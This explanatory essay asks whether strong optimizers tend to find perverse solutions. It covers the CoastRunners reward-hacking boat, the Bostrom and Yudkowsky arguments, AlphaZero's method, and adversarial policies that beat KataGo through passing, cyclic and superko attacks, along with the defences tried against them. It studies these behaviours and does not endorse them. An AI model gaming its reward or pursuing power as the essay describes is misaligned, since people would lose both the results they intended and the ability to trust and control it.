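# Powerful Optimizers That Did What Was Intended, and What They Show About AI Risk

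## The claim that strong optimization finds perverse solutions

An optimizer is a process that searches many candidates for one that scores highly on some measure. A route planner that compares thousands of possible journeys is an optimizer, and so is the training procedure that adjusts a neural network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. According to a classic argument about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a very powerful optimizer with a slightly wrong measure will tend to find perverse solutions, which score well but fail to deliver what the designers wanted, much as a genie might grant a wish to the letter.

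But some of the most powerful optimizers ever built have done more or less what people asked. Whether that counts against the argument depends on the exact claim and the kind of optimizer it covers.

### Training, search and the written objective

Most AI systems fit what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the standard model, in which people define an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes two versions. A problem-solving program receives a cost function and a goal, and looks for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal and minimizes the cost function. A reinforcement learning system receives a reward function, and learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible over time.

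The problem-solver searches at run time, considering many possible sequences of actions for each new problem and picking the best it can find. In reinforcement learning, most of the search happens during training, when the procedure tries out different behaviors and strengthens those that earn reward. The finished policy may not search at all. Some systems, including the strongest game-playing programs, search at both stages.

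The difference affects how strange solutions could arise. A run-time search directly pursues its objective and can find a new way to achieve it at any time. A trained policy repeats what scored well in training, which may already be strange, but it doesn't necessarily search for anything stranger. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines a house-tidying machine made of many if-then reflexes. Such a machine could tidy reliably, and there would be no reason to expect it to discover strange new ways of doing so.

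In both cases, the optimizer works from a written objective, which is the score, reward or test it receives. The intended outcome is what the designers wanted, whether or not they wrote it down. A written objective is a proxy when it is used in place of an intended outcome and can diverge from it.

The standard illustration is an experiment with the video game CoastRunners, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016). Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games and trained an agent on it by reinforcement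 learning.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way around the track, but it scored 20 percent more than human players on average. Its written objective was to score points, but the intended outcome was a fast finish. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), a textbook treatment of the episode, describes the score as a proxy for winning. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking when the score is a training reward.

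The boat circled because of its reward, not because it was poorly trained. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) discusses the boat as a case of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent intermediate rewards on the way to a goal. Shaping can change which policy is optimal, and here it made going in circles optimal, so better training would have made the boat better at circling.

DeepMind notes an exception for "potential-based" rewards, where the designer assigns a number to every position and rewards the agent by the change in that number as it moves. Ignoring any discount for delay, the changes around a closed loop add up to zero, so the agent gains nothing by circling. The boat's reward was not potential-based, since its targets gave a reward on every lap.

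### Three versions of the claim

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he called the problem perverse instantiation. Wolf-Brenner's *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions* quotes the book's definition, in which an AI meets the stated criteria of its goal in a way that "violates the intentions of the programmers". Suppose the goal is to make people smile. The programmers have jokes in mind, but paralyzing everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin also works, and more efficiently. If they forbid interference with facial muscles, the AI can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. John Danaher, who retold the argument for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, explains that programmers miss these options because human habits of thought filter them out before anyone considers them,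 while an AI may have no such filter.

One objection is that any machine clever enough to do this would know what the programmers meant. Bostrom accepts that it might, but replies that knowing this would not change its goal, which is the one they wrote. His reply depends on the orthogonality thesis, which he named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

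Wolf-Brenner finds a different weakness, in the word "intentions". In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Move 37 of their second game helped it win and surprised everyone watching. By AlphaGo's estimate, a human player would have chosen that move one time in 10,000. The programmers did not intend the move, at least not in advance, but nobody would call it perverse, because it helped them win at Go, as they wanted. People use optimizers because they hope for solutions they have not thought of. The test of a perverse solution therefore has to be whether the intended outcome failed, however surprising the solution was.

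Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has a version of the claim that explains more about why the failures should occur. *Edge instantiation*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, states that for most objectives people might try to formalize or teach, the highest-scoring solution will lie at an extreme edge of the solution space, where it looks weird to a human observer.

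The researcher Bill Hibbard once suggested training AI to make humans smile, using pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that the result would be a universe tiled with tiny molecular smiley faces. A fixed stock of matter M can make at most M/m faces of mass m. If the objective counts only the number of faces, the score is highest when m is the smallest mass a face can have. A good enough search will therefore arrive at tiny faces because they maximize the objective, not because of a random misreading of an ambiguous word.

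Arbital also explains that obvious patches tend not to help, because each one removes one extreme solution and leaves another as the new maximum. A machine told to fill a cauldron might flood the workplace because more water scores higher. If it is forbidden to move more than 50 kilograms, it can build other machines to move the rest. If its score stops rising after four buckets, it can still keep refilling the cauldron to raise the chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent.

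*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) gives the shortest and most general version of the claim. When a system optimizes a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable.

An optimizer pushes a variable that the score leaves unconstrained to an extreme when that variable competes with the counted ones for the same thing, as the size and number of the faces compete for matter. If the omitted variable has no connection with the score, the optimizer has no reason to change it. When they do compete, each reduction in the omitted variable raises the score a little, so a thorough search keeps reducing it until it reaches a limit. In Arbital's example, an optimizer that maximizes human safety will drive human freedom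 to zero, because almost any freedom carries some danger.

Russell pairs this point with a separate claim about power-seeking. As AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* (2017) describes it, a sufficiently capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources, whatever its task. A solution can be perverse without any power-seeking, as in the boat example, so the two claims need different evidence.

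### From possible to expected

Almost nobody disputes that perverse solutions exist. The boat alone shows that they do, and researchers have collected many more examples from simulators and games. The argument for risk depends on a stronger claim, that people should expect strong search to find such solutions. Arbital makes this claim explicitly, describing a "systematic tendency" towards extremes. Russell makes it more cautiously, with the word "often". Clark and Amodei drew a warning from the boat but also observed that an imperfect proxy often works well.

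Several writers have questioned the step. Stuart Armstrong, in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, calls Russell's statement "not immediately obvious". Armstrong imagines an AI that makes widgets. If it must make as many as possible, taking over the world is its best plan. If it only has to make 15, an efficient factory will do, and there seems to be no reason to push anything to an extreme. Armstrong then finds a problem with the modest target too. Let v be the number of widgets, and let the AI lose (v − 15)² for missing the target. Its expected score is

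−var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

where E[v] is the average number of widgets and var(v) measures how much the number varies by chance. Ordinary good work brings the second term to zero. The first term still rewards the AI for squeezing chance out of the process, for example by building spare capacity or taking control of its suppliers. This does show that a modest target is no guarantee of modest behavior. How far the squeezing goes, though, depends on what the AI is able to do, and the formula is silent on that.

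*AGI is likely to be cautious*, an essay on the same passage from Russell, objects that omitted variables are likely to reach extreme values only if the optimizer knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. This is partly right, since extreme plans are often fragile. But ignorance makes an optimizer careful only about things that could lower its score, so it doesn't protect variables that the score leaves out.

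Grace objects that showing an objective is imperfect is not enough, because it may still be close enough, and nobody knows how close that is. Grace also doubts that modern systems make the kind of error the argument assumes. Someone who writes down human values from memory may leave out a whole component, much as a child drawing a face may forget the nose, but programs that learn from photographs almost never produce a face without a nose. This is a fair point against examples that depend on a single clumsy sentence, such as "make us smile". Still, a face generator produces typical faces, while edge instantiation is about a kind of request nobody makes of it, such as asking for the one image, out of all possible images, that a face detector would score highest.

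### The challenge from the successes

By this reasoning, perverse solutions should be most visible where search is strongest, but the record there looks good. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play, and it beats any human at them through legitimate play. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins well enough for biologists to rely on it. Learned systems arrange components on computer chips, compilers rewrite software to run faster, and theorem provers produce proofs that a computer can check line by line. All of these systems search through enormous numbers of candidates, and people in each field have largely got what they wanted. If strong optimization of an imperfect objective does tend to produce perverse solutions, it is reasonable to ask why these systems did not fail as the boat did.

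A defender of the argument can reply that in some of these fields the objective may have been exact, in which case the argument never applied. In others, engineers may have corrected the objective each time it misfired, so the good result reflects their work as well as the optimizer's. Arbital adds that a limited system may have only normal-looking strategies within reach, and so behave well until it gains access to extreme ones. This last reply deserves some suspicion because it can explain away any success. It is testable only when someone can say what kept the extreme strategies out of reach. To seriously weaken the argument, a case would need a strong search on an objective with real gaps that nobody repaired, and a result that still gave people what they wanted.

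Five questions help to tell these possibilities apart, and the boat shows how each of them works.

1. Does the written objective equal the intended outcome? For the boat it did not, since points and finishing first are different things. In other cases the two may be identical, or so close that the gap rarely matters.

2. Are the possible actions closed? In a closed domain, known rules fix what the optimizer can do and what follows from it. An open-world goal depends on people and surroundings that no set of rules fully describes. The boat raced in a closed domain and still went wrong, so closure alone does not prevent specification gaming. It does limit the damage: the agent could set fire to nothing except a picture of a boat.

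3. Can the optimizer influence or fool its evaluator, the program or procedure that scores each candidate? The boat did neither. The game counted every target correctly, and the fault was in what it counted. Matters are different when the evaluator is a person, who may be misled, or a simulation with errors in its physics, because then a candidate can earn a score that it does not deserve even by the evaluator's own standard.

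4. Does anyone check the output before using it? A check can be a laboratory test, an engineer's review or an exact checker, a program meant to accept a candidate only if some formally stated property holds. Checking does not stop a search from finding perverse solutions, but it can stop people from acting on them. With the boat, a look at the screen was enough.

5. What did people repair during development? Clark and Amodei suggested several remedies for the boat, such as having the agent imitate human players or learn from similar games, and thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling. Had the team added that feedback before publishing anything, CoastRunners might now appear on the list of successes. Accounts of finished systems often leave such corrections out, so this question can be the hardest of the five to answer.

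## AlphaZero: winning under exact rules

AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, is a good first test of the claim about perverse solutions because its search is very strong and its objective is simple enough to write out in full.

AlphaZero came at the end of a series of Go programs. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Both versions started by imitating human experts and then improved through reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it began with random play and knew only the rules. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger version trained for 40 days and won 89 of 100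 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

AlphaZero uses nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero, without the parts that suit only Go. For example, because the Go board is symmetric, AlphaGo Zero rotated and reflected each position to get eight training positions from one. That doesn't work in chess, where pawns only move forward.

### How it chooses moves and learns

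AlphaZero has two main parts, a neural network and a tree search. The network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move. It also produces a number v between −1 and +1, which estimates the game's outcome for the player whose turn it is (−1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win). The network starts with random weights, so both outputs are useless at first.

The search uses the network to look ahead. It builds a tree that starts from the current position and branches with each possible move. For every move in the tree it keeps the network's probability P, the number of visits N, and the average value Q of the positions it has found beyond that move. Each simulation starts from the current position and works down the tree, at every step taking the move with the highest value of

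Q + k × P × √T / (1 + N)

where T is the total number of visits to all the moves available at that point and k is a constant. Q favors moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula, the exploration term, favors moves that the network considers likely but the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the search updates N and Q for every move on the path that led there.

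Suppose that k is 1, that a position has three legal moves, and that the search has made 16 visits so far.

| Move | P | N | Q | Exploration term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The square root of 16 is 4, so the exploration term for B is 0.3 × 4 / 5 = 0.24. The search picks B, even though the network rated A as twice as likely, because it has visited B less. If the new position beyond B has a value of 0.6, the average for B rises from 0.10 to 0.20 and its sum to about 0.41, so the search tries B again. This time it finds a strong reply by the opponent, with a value of −0.8. The average for B drops to 0.03 and its sum to about 0.22, so the search goes back to A, whose sum is now 0.31.

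In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move, then picked a move at random, with probability proportional to its visits. If the search above stopped after 18 visits, with 11 to A, 6 to B and 1 to C, the program would play A 61 percent of the time. In matches, it normally played the most visited move.

When a game of self-play ends, the rules give its result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. The training procedure then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

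(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

π is the share of visits that each move received, p is the probability that the network gave it, and θ stands for the network's internal numbers. The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match the visit shares, so the network learns to predict in one step what the search took hundreds of steps to find. The third keeps the internal numbers small. If the network estimated v = 0.1 for the position in the example and the player went on to win, the first term would be 0.81 and the second about 0.84. Training would raise the estimate for similar positions and shift some probability from C to B. The improved network then guides a stronger search, which produces better games to learn from.

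Search at run time greatly improves play even after training. Silver and colleagues measured AlphaGo Zero on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points higher wins about 75 percent of games. The network was rated 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with search.

AlphaZero's only reward is the result of the game, so it earns nothing for capturing a piece or controlling the center. This sets it apart from the CoastRunners boat, which earned points along the way, and from other chess engines of its day. AlphaZero's main opponent, the open-source engine Stockfish, judged positions by a weighted sum of human-designed features, including material, pawn structure and king safety. These are usually good proxies for winning, but AlphaZero often gave up material when that helped it win. In *AlphaZero really is that good*, McGourty (2018) reports that Matthew Sadler, a former British champion, counted seven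 pawn sacrifices in a single game.

Early in training, AlphaGo Zero appeared to pursue a proxy. After three hours, it focused on capturing stones, much like a human beginner. By 70 hours, it was playing balanced games with several battles at once. Unlike the boat's circling, the focus on capturing went away with more training, because a player who takes stones at every chance loses to a better one.

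### The matches and the objections

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., December 2017) reported AlphaZero's first results, from three matches of 100 games each. AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It won 90 games and lost 8 against Elmo, the world champion shogi program, and won 60 games of Go against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero.

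Chess programmers were unhappy with the match conditions. In *AlphaZero Chess*, Doggers quotes Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers. Each program had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its ability to save time for critical moments, which its developers had put a lot of work into. The version of Stockfish was a year old and ran with more search threads than anyone had properly tested and far too little memory for storing positions it had already analyzed. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected to the hardware, comparing Stockfish's machine to a laptop and AlphaZero's to a supercomputer.

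A year later the team published new matches in the journal *Science*. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, with three hours for each side plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it had when it won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a leading competition for chess programs. Chess Programming Wiki's *AlphaZero* records that Stockfish also had 32 gigabytes of memory for stored positions instead of one gigabyte, and tables of perfect play for endings with up to six pieces. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, for a score of 574.5 to 425.5. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book.

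AlphaZero won 91.2 percent of its shogi games against Elmo and 61 percent of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. The version of AlphaGo Zero it played was not the strongest one, which had trained for more than four times as many steps.

These matches dealt with most of Romstad's complaints, but whether the hardware was fair is harder to settle. AlphaZero used four of Google's tensor processing units, chips designed for neural networks, which Stockfish could not have made use of. But Stockfish examined about 60 million positions per second and AlphaZero only 60,000. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and fell behind with a thirtieth. McGourty adds that Stockfish 10, which had just come out, might have done better. All of these objections concern the size of AlphaZero's lead over another superhuman program, and none of the critics suggested that it had won by anything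 other than good chess.

Engines based on AlphaZero's method are still among the best at chess, but they no longer lead. Volunteers rebuilt the method as an open-source engine, Leela Chess Zero, which won the TCEC final in 2019. Stockfish has won the last 12 seasons. It beat Leela 57.5 to 42.5 in 2025, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*. Leela missed the final in the season that ended in April 2026, and Stockfish beat the newcomer Reckless 59 to 41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Leela scored 50 percent against Stockfish in an earlier stage of that season, but Blass (2026) gives that result no weight in the forum discussion *TCEC S29 Superfinal* because the stage has so few games.

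Stockfish now also uses a neural network to evaluate positions, but it has kept its own kind of search. So different optimizers have far surpassed humans at chess, and all of them win through ordinary play. This suggests that the good behavior comes more from chess than from anything special about AlphaZero.

### Why there was little to exploit

People wanted a program that wins at chess, and the rules of chess define exactly what a win is, so the written objective and the intended outcome are almost identical. Checkmate is itself a win, unlike the points in the boat race, which only stood in for winning.

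The rules also fix what the program can do. AlphaZero's network has outputs for 4,672 conceivable chess moves, and the program sets the probability of every illegal one to zero before choosing. It has no way to tamper with the clock or distract its opponent.

The simulator is also the game itself, with no simulated physics to get wrong. It applies the rules of chess, so any position it reaches is a real chess position. Silver and colleagues state that the program knows the rules perfectly and uses them to generate positions, decide when a game is over and score the result.

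However, most positions in the search are unfinished games, so their scores come from the network, which makes mistakes. A search for the highest score will tend to find positions that the network overrates. This is a small version of the general problem with proxies, and Silver and colleagues took it seriously. Conventional chess engines use alpha-beta search, which assumes that each side will choose its best move at every level. When a neural network scores the positions, this method carries the largest errors to the top of the tree. AlphaZero instead averages over many positions, so the errors tend to cancel out.

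Training provides a second safeguard. If the program keeps choosing positions it overrates, it will lose games from them, and those losses will lower its estimates. Because the rules determine who wins, this correction happens without anyone having to notice the problem. But it only works for positions that come up in self-play. AlphaZero trained to beat copies of itself, while people wanted a program that could beat anyone. Researchers have since beaten strong Go programs by leading them into positions they handle badly.

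### What the designers still had to decide

Even with exact rules, the team had to choose how to score games. Human Go players stop when they agree that the boundaries of each side's territory are settled. If a game ends before that, the Chinese, Japanese and Korean rules do not give a well-defined score, and a program that plays at random will often stop too early. Silver and colleagues therefore trained AlphaGo Zero under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which can score any position, but scored its matches by Chinese rules, so it trained on a slightly different game from the one it played in matches.

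The team also stopped Go games after 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board, and scored them as they stood. In chess and shogi, AlphaZero's designers counted any game that ran past a set length as a draw. In principle, this gave a losing player a reason to stall for a draw. But the winning player was equally good and had just as strong a reason to finish in time, so this loophole was much weaker than the boat's lagoon.

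To save computing time, AlphaGo Zero resigned games that looked lost. This was risky because it replaced the result under the rules with the network's own estimate. If the network wrongly rated a certain type of position as lost, the program would resign every time and the error would go undetected. The designers guarded against this by disabling resignation in a tenth of the games. They used those games to set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5 percent of resignations gave up a game the program could have won.

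AlphaZero's designers had to decide how much to value a draw. AlphaGo Zero estimated its probability of winning, which is enough for Go because games normally have a winner. Chess games often end in a draw, so AlphaZero maximizes the expected result, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A certain draw is then worth as much as a gamble with a 40 percent chance of winning, a 40 percent chance of losing and a 20 percent chance of a draw. Under soccer league scoring, with 3 points for a win and 1 for a draw, the gamble would be worth 1.4 points and the certain draw only 1, so the program would have learned to take more risks. Neither scoring is a mistake, but chess tournaments already had a usual scoring, in which a draw is worth half a win.

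### Winning by half a point

Observers noticed that AlphaGo often played slack moves when it was ahead, giving up points for no visible reason. It did this because it maximized its chance of winning, not its margin. Suppose one move has a 90 percent chance of winning by 20 points, another has a 95 percent chance of winning by 1 point, and a loss after either would be by 5 points. The first move has an expected margin of 17.5 points and the second 0.7, so a program that maximized its margin would choose the first. AlphaGo would choose the second because it is more likely to win.

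When the program is far ahead, it may give up points without gaining anything in return. Nearly every sensible move wins, so their values are all close to +1. A move that wastes ten points can rank highest because of a tiny difference in the estimates, and the objective doesn't penalize the lost points.

*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016), written during the match against Lee Sedol, treats this as an illustration of edge instantiation. Professionals expected a strong player to build a visible lead, because in human play a lead usually accompanies winning. AlphaGo's objective did not include the size of the lead, and its play seemed to give the lead up. Some commentators thought Lee was doing well in games he may have been losing all along. After AlphaGo made some strange moves and lost the fourth game, Yudkowsky added the caution that the games might have looked close because of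 a quirk in its search method, not because its play was superhuman. In May 2017 a stronger version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point in the first game of their match. The narrow margin is consistent with an objective that ignores the size of the lead, although one close game can't prove that explanation.

AlphaGo gave up margin whenever doing so made a win slightly more certain, much as Russell's argument about omitted variables would predict. But it didn't push the margin to an extreme, because it gained nothing from winning as narrowly as possible. If a large margin was the safest route to a win, it would play for one.

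Whether AlphaGo's slack moves count as unintended behavior depends on what people wanted. DeepMind wanted a program that wins, and under the rules of Go a win by half a point is as good as a win by 50. The moves surprised people, but they are not specification gaming, because AlphaGo still achieved the intended outcome. If anyone relied on a proxy, it was the human commentators, who judged the games by territory. For a student who wants to learn which endgame moves gain the most points, or a gambler paid by the point, the margin is part of the intended outcome, and AlphaGo's objective leaves it out.

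## How superhuman Go programs lose to simple adversaries

AlphaGo still won despite its slack moves. KataGo, a later Go program built on AlphaZero's method, has lost thousands of games to an opponent that human amateurs can beat. Its objective was as exact as AlphaZero's, so the losses must have another cause.

David Wu, a programmer and Go player, created KataGo and released it as open-source software in 2019. It learns far more efficiently than AlphaZero did. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that the name refers to kata, the martial arts forms people practice alone, because the program also improves by playing only against itself.

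### Training an opponent for one victim

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversarial policy, a player whose only task is to beat one particular opponent by exploiting its weaknesses. The opponent, or victim, was a frozen copy of the strongest KataGo network of the time, so it could not learn from its defeats. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its advantage came from preparing with gray-box access, meaning it could give KataGo's network any board position and see the output, but not the network's internal numbers. Anyone who runs a copy of KataGo has at least this much access.

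The training resembled AlphaZero's, except that the adversary played against KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. In self-play, a program's tree search can predict the opponent's replies with the program's own network, because the opponent is a copy. The adversary's search instead sampled KataGo's replies from the move probabilities given by KataGo's network.

Suppose a trap has one good reply, and KataGo's network gives that reply a 2 percent probability. An ordinary search would find the reply and abandon the trap, but in the adversary's search the trap usually succeeds, so it is rated highly.

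This treats KataGo as if it moved without any search, which underestimates its strength. Wang and colleagues also tried running a full KataGo search at each of its turns, but that multiplied the computation by the number of visits in KataGo's search, so they mostly modeled KataGo without search.

The adversary began with random weights and would have lost almost every game against KataGo at full strength. It therefore trained first against early, weak KataGo networks and moved to a stronger one whenever it won often enough. In the last stages of the main attack, it played the strongest network with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

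### The passing attack

The first adversary won on what critics called a technicality. When human players agree that a game is over, they also agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. KataGo used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which a computer scores the board almost exactly as it stands. An empty area counts for a player only if no enemy stones border it.

The adversary secured one corner and left a few stones scattered in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. A human would have called those stones dead. KataGo passed and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. KataGo got no points for its large area because the stray stones were still there.

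This adversary won 99.9 percent of its games when KataGo played without search. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics chip, or 0.13 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. When KataGo searched even a little, at eight visits per move, the adversary won only 15 percent of games using a model of its opponent that took less compute, but 88 percent using the full model.

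Some Go players suspected that KataGo had passed because it was following human custom, under which it had already won. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play. The network also receives the rules as part of its input, and it had trained on the rule set it lost under at least as often as on any other.

The reply answers the charge of unfairness, but the critics have a point that the defeats can matter little. For someone who wants a practice partner, it is a minor problem if the program passes in a position that any human would score as its win.

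The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while passing might still change the result. The patched version won all 1,000 games against the passing adversary, but the patch created a new weakness. In a standoff called seki, whichever player moves first loses stones, so both players should pass. The patched program had to move in these standoffs, and another adversary learned to set them up.

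### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues next trained an adversary against the patched program, which exposed a much more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group in a closed ring around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Human players easily see the danger, but KataGo leaves the ring undefended until it is too late. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99 percent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

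The attack also works against KataGo without the patch, even when it searches far more than it needs to beat any human. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman beyond 128 visits per move. The adversary used 600 visits in all of these games:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
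| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search does help KataGo, but slowly. At 10 million visits, one move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary gained nothing from searching beyond 600 visits, which suggests it wins by exploiting KataGo's weakness rather than by looking further ahead.

Training this adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. Much of that compute ran KataGo's own search during the training games, and the adversary played less than 2 percent as many games as KataGo had. Amateurs still beat the adversary. If it had learned to play better Go, it would beat them as easily as KataGo does.

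Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A player of its general ability should win almost no games against either.

People adapted the adversary's strategy much better. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other players have used cyclic attacks against several more programs, including FineArt and Sai.

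AlphaZero's method is vulnerable too. At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues trained a similar adversary against a replica of AlphaZero. The adversary won 65 percent of games when the replica used 800 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the replica played at least as well as a top-200 professional at that setting.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

Novices can learn to defend against the cyclic attack, but training gave KataGo only a partial defense. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used 32 visits per move. But after more training against the improved networks, the adversary won 47 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

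*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2025) tested this defense on later networks, which had received more than twice as much of the special training. It also tested two other defenses.

One defense was iterated adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, a KataGo network learned to beat the latest adversary, and then the adversary learned to beat the improved network. While training, KataGo played 18 percent of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

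The other was a new kind of network. KataGo and the other programs known to be vulnerable probably all used convolutional networks, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighboring points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals.

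They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

| Defense | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special positions, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Special positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Special positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Cyclic, by the final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
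| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Cyclic, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did make attacks harder. Training the separate adversary took less than 5 percent of the compute used to train its victim, but it almost stopped winning when the victim searched more. The final adversary from the nine rounds did much better against more search, but training it took 26 percent of the victim's compute. The vision transformer lost 2.5 percent of its games at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had not been trained against it. This makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the cause of the vulnerability.

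The gift attack exploits Go's "superko" rule instead of rings. The rule forbids a move that would repeat an earlier board position. KataGo gives away two stones in a shape where it could normally take one back, but here the rule forbids the recapture, and the adversary's dead group comes back to life. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defense experiments, a KataGo developer reported that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the superko rule is changed. The rule almost never matters in ordinary games, so the network had apparently not learned the exception. This blind spot is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than the cyclic one.

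A design that mixes convolutional and transformer layers may do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that such a design cut the cyclic adversary's success rate from 70 to 24 percent on a set of 24 games. But those games came from an existing adversary, and KataGo's special training also worked well against the old attack before failing against new ones.

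### KataGo in 2026

In the Go Magic interview, published in March 2026, Wu says KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because it has been trained on many more examples. But Wu considers the weakness "still unsolved" as a research problem. Rings vary in size, in the eyes they contain and in the fights around them, and some rare combinations still cause mistakes.

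KataGo has also become stronger overall. Its training site announced a very strong new network in April 2026, and the project released transformer-based networks that summer. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports in *Transformers are here* that these networks misread complicated fights less often. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates don't apply directly to these versions. But their vision transformer lost to the cyclic attack, so switching to transformers is not enough to make a program safe from it.

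In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that Shin had five hours for the deciding game and KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Shin avoided fights, built up territory and won by 11.5 points. He played sound, ordinary Go and needed the head start, whereas Pelrine had given an earlier version of KataGo a nine-stone head start and won by attacking its blind spot.

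### Is this a specification failure?

KataGo's failure in these games is a gap in learned competence, probably caused by what its training covered. It isn't specification gaming, which produces a high score, because the rules counted each game as a loss. More training on ring positions makes KataGo better at winning, which is what people want.

In self-play, a program's only opponent is a copy of itself, with the same habits and blind spots. If neither copy can attack a ring, neither learns to defend one. A group is safe if it has two eyes, which are enclosed empty spaces that the opponent cannot fill. Wu gives the example of a common rule of thumb that judges whether an eye is real by counting how many of the four points diagonal to it the opponent controls. The rule works for most groups but can fail for a ring, where two eyes that look false may keep the group alive. A network rarely encounters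 this exception in ordinary games.

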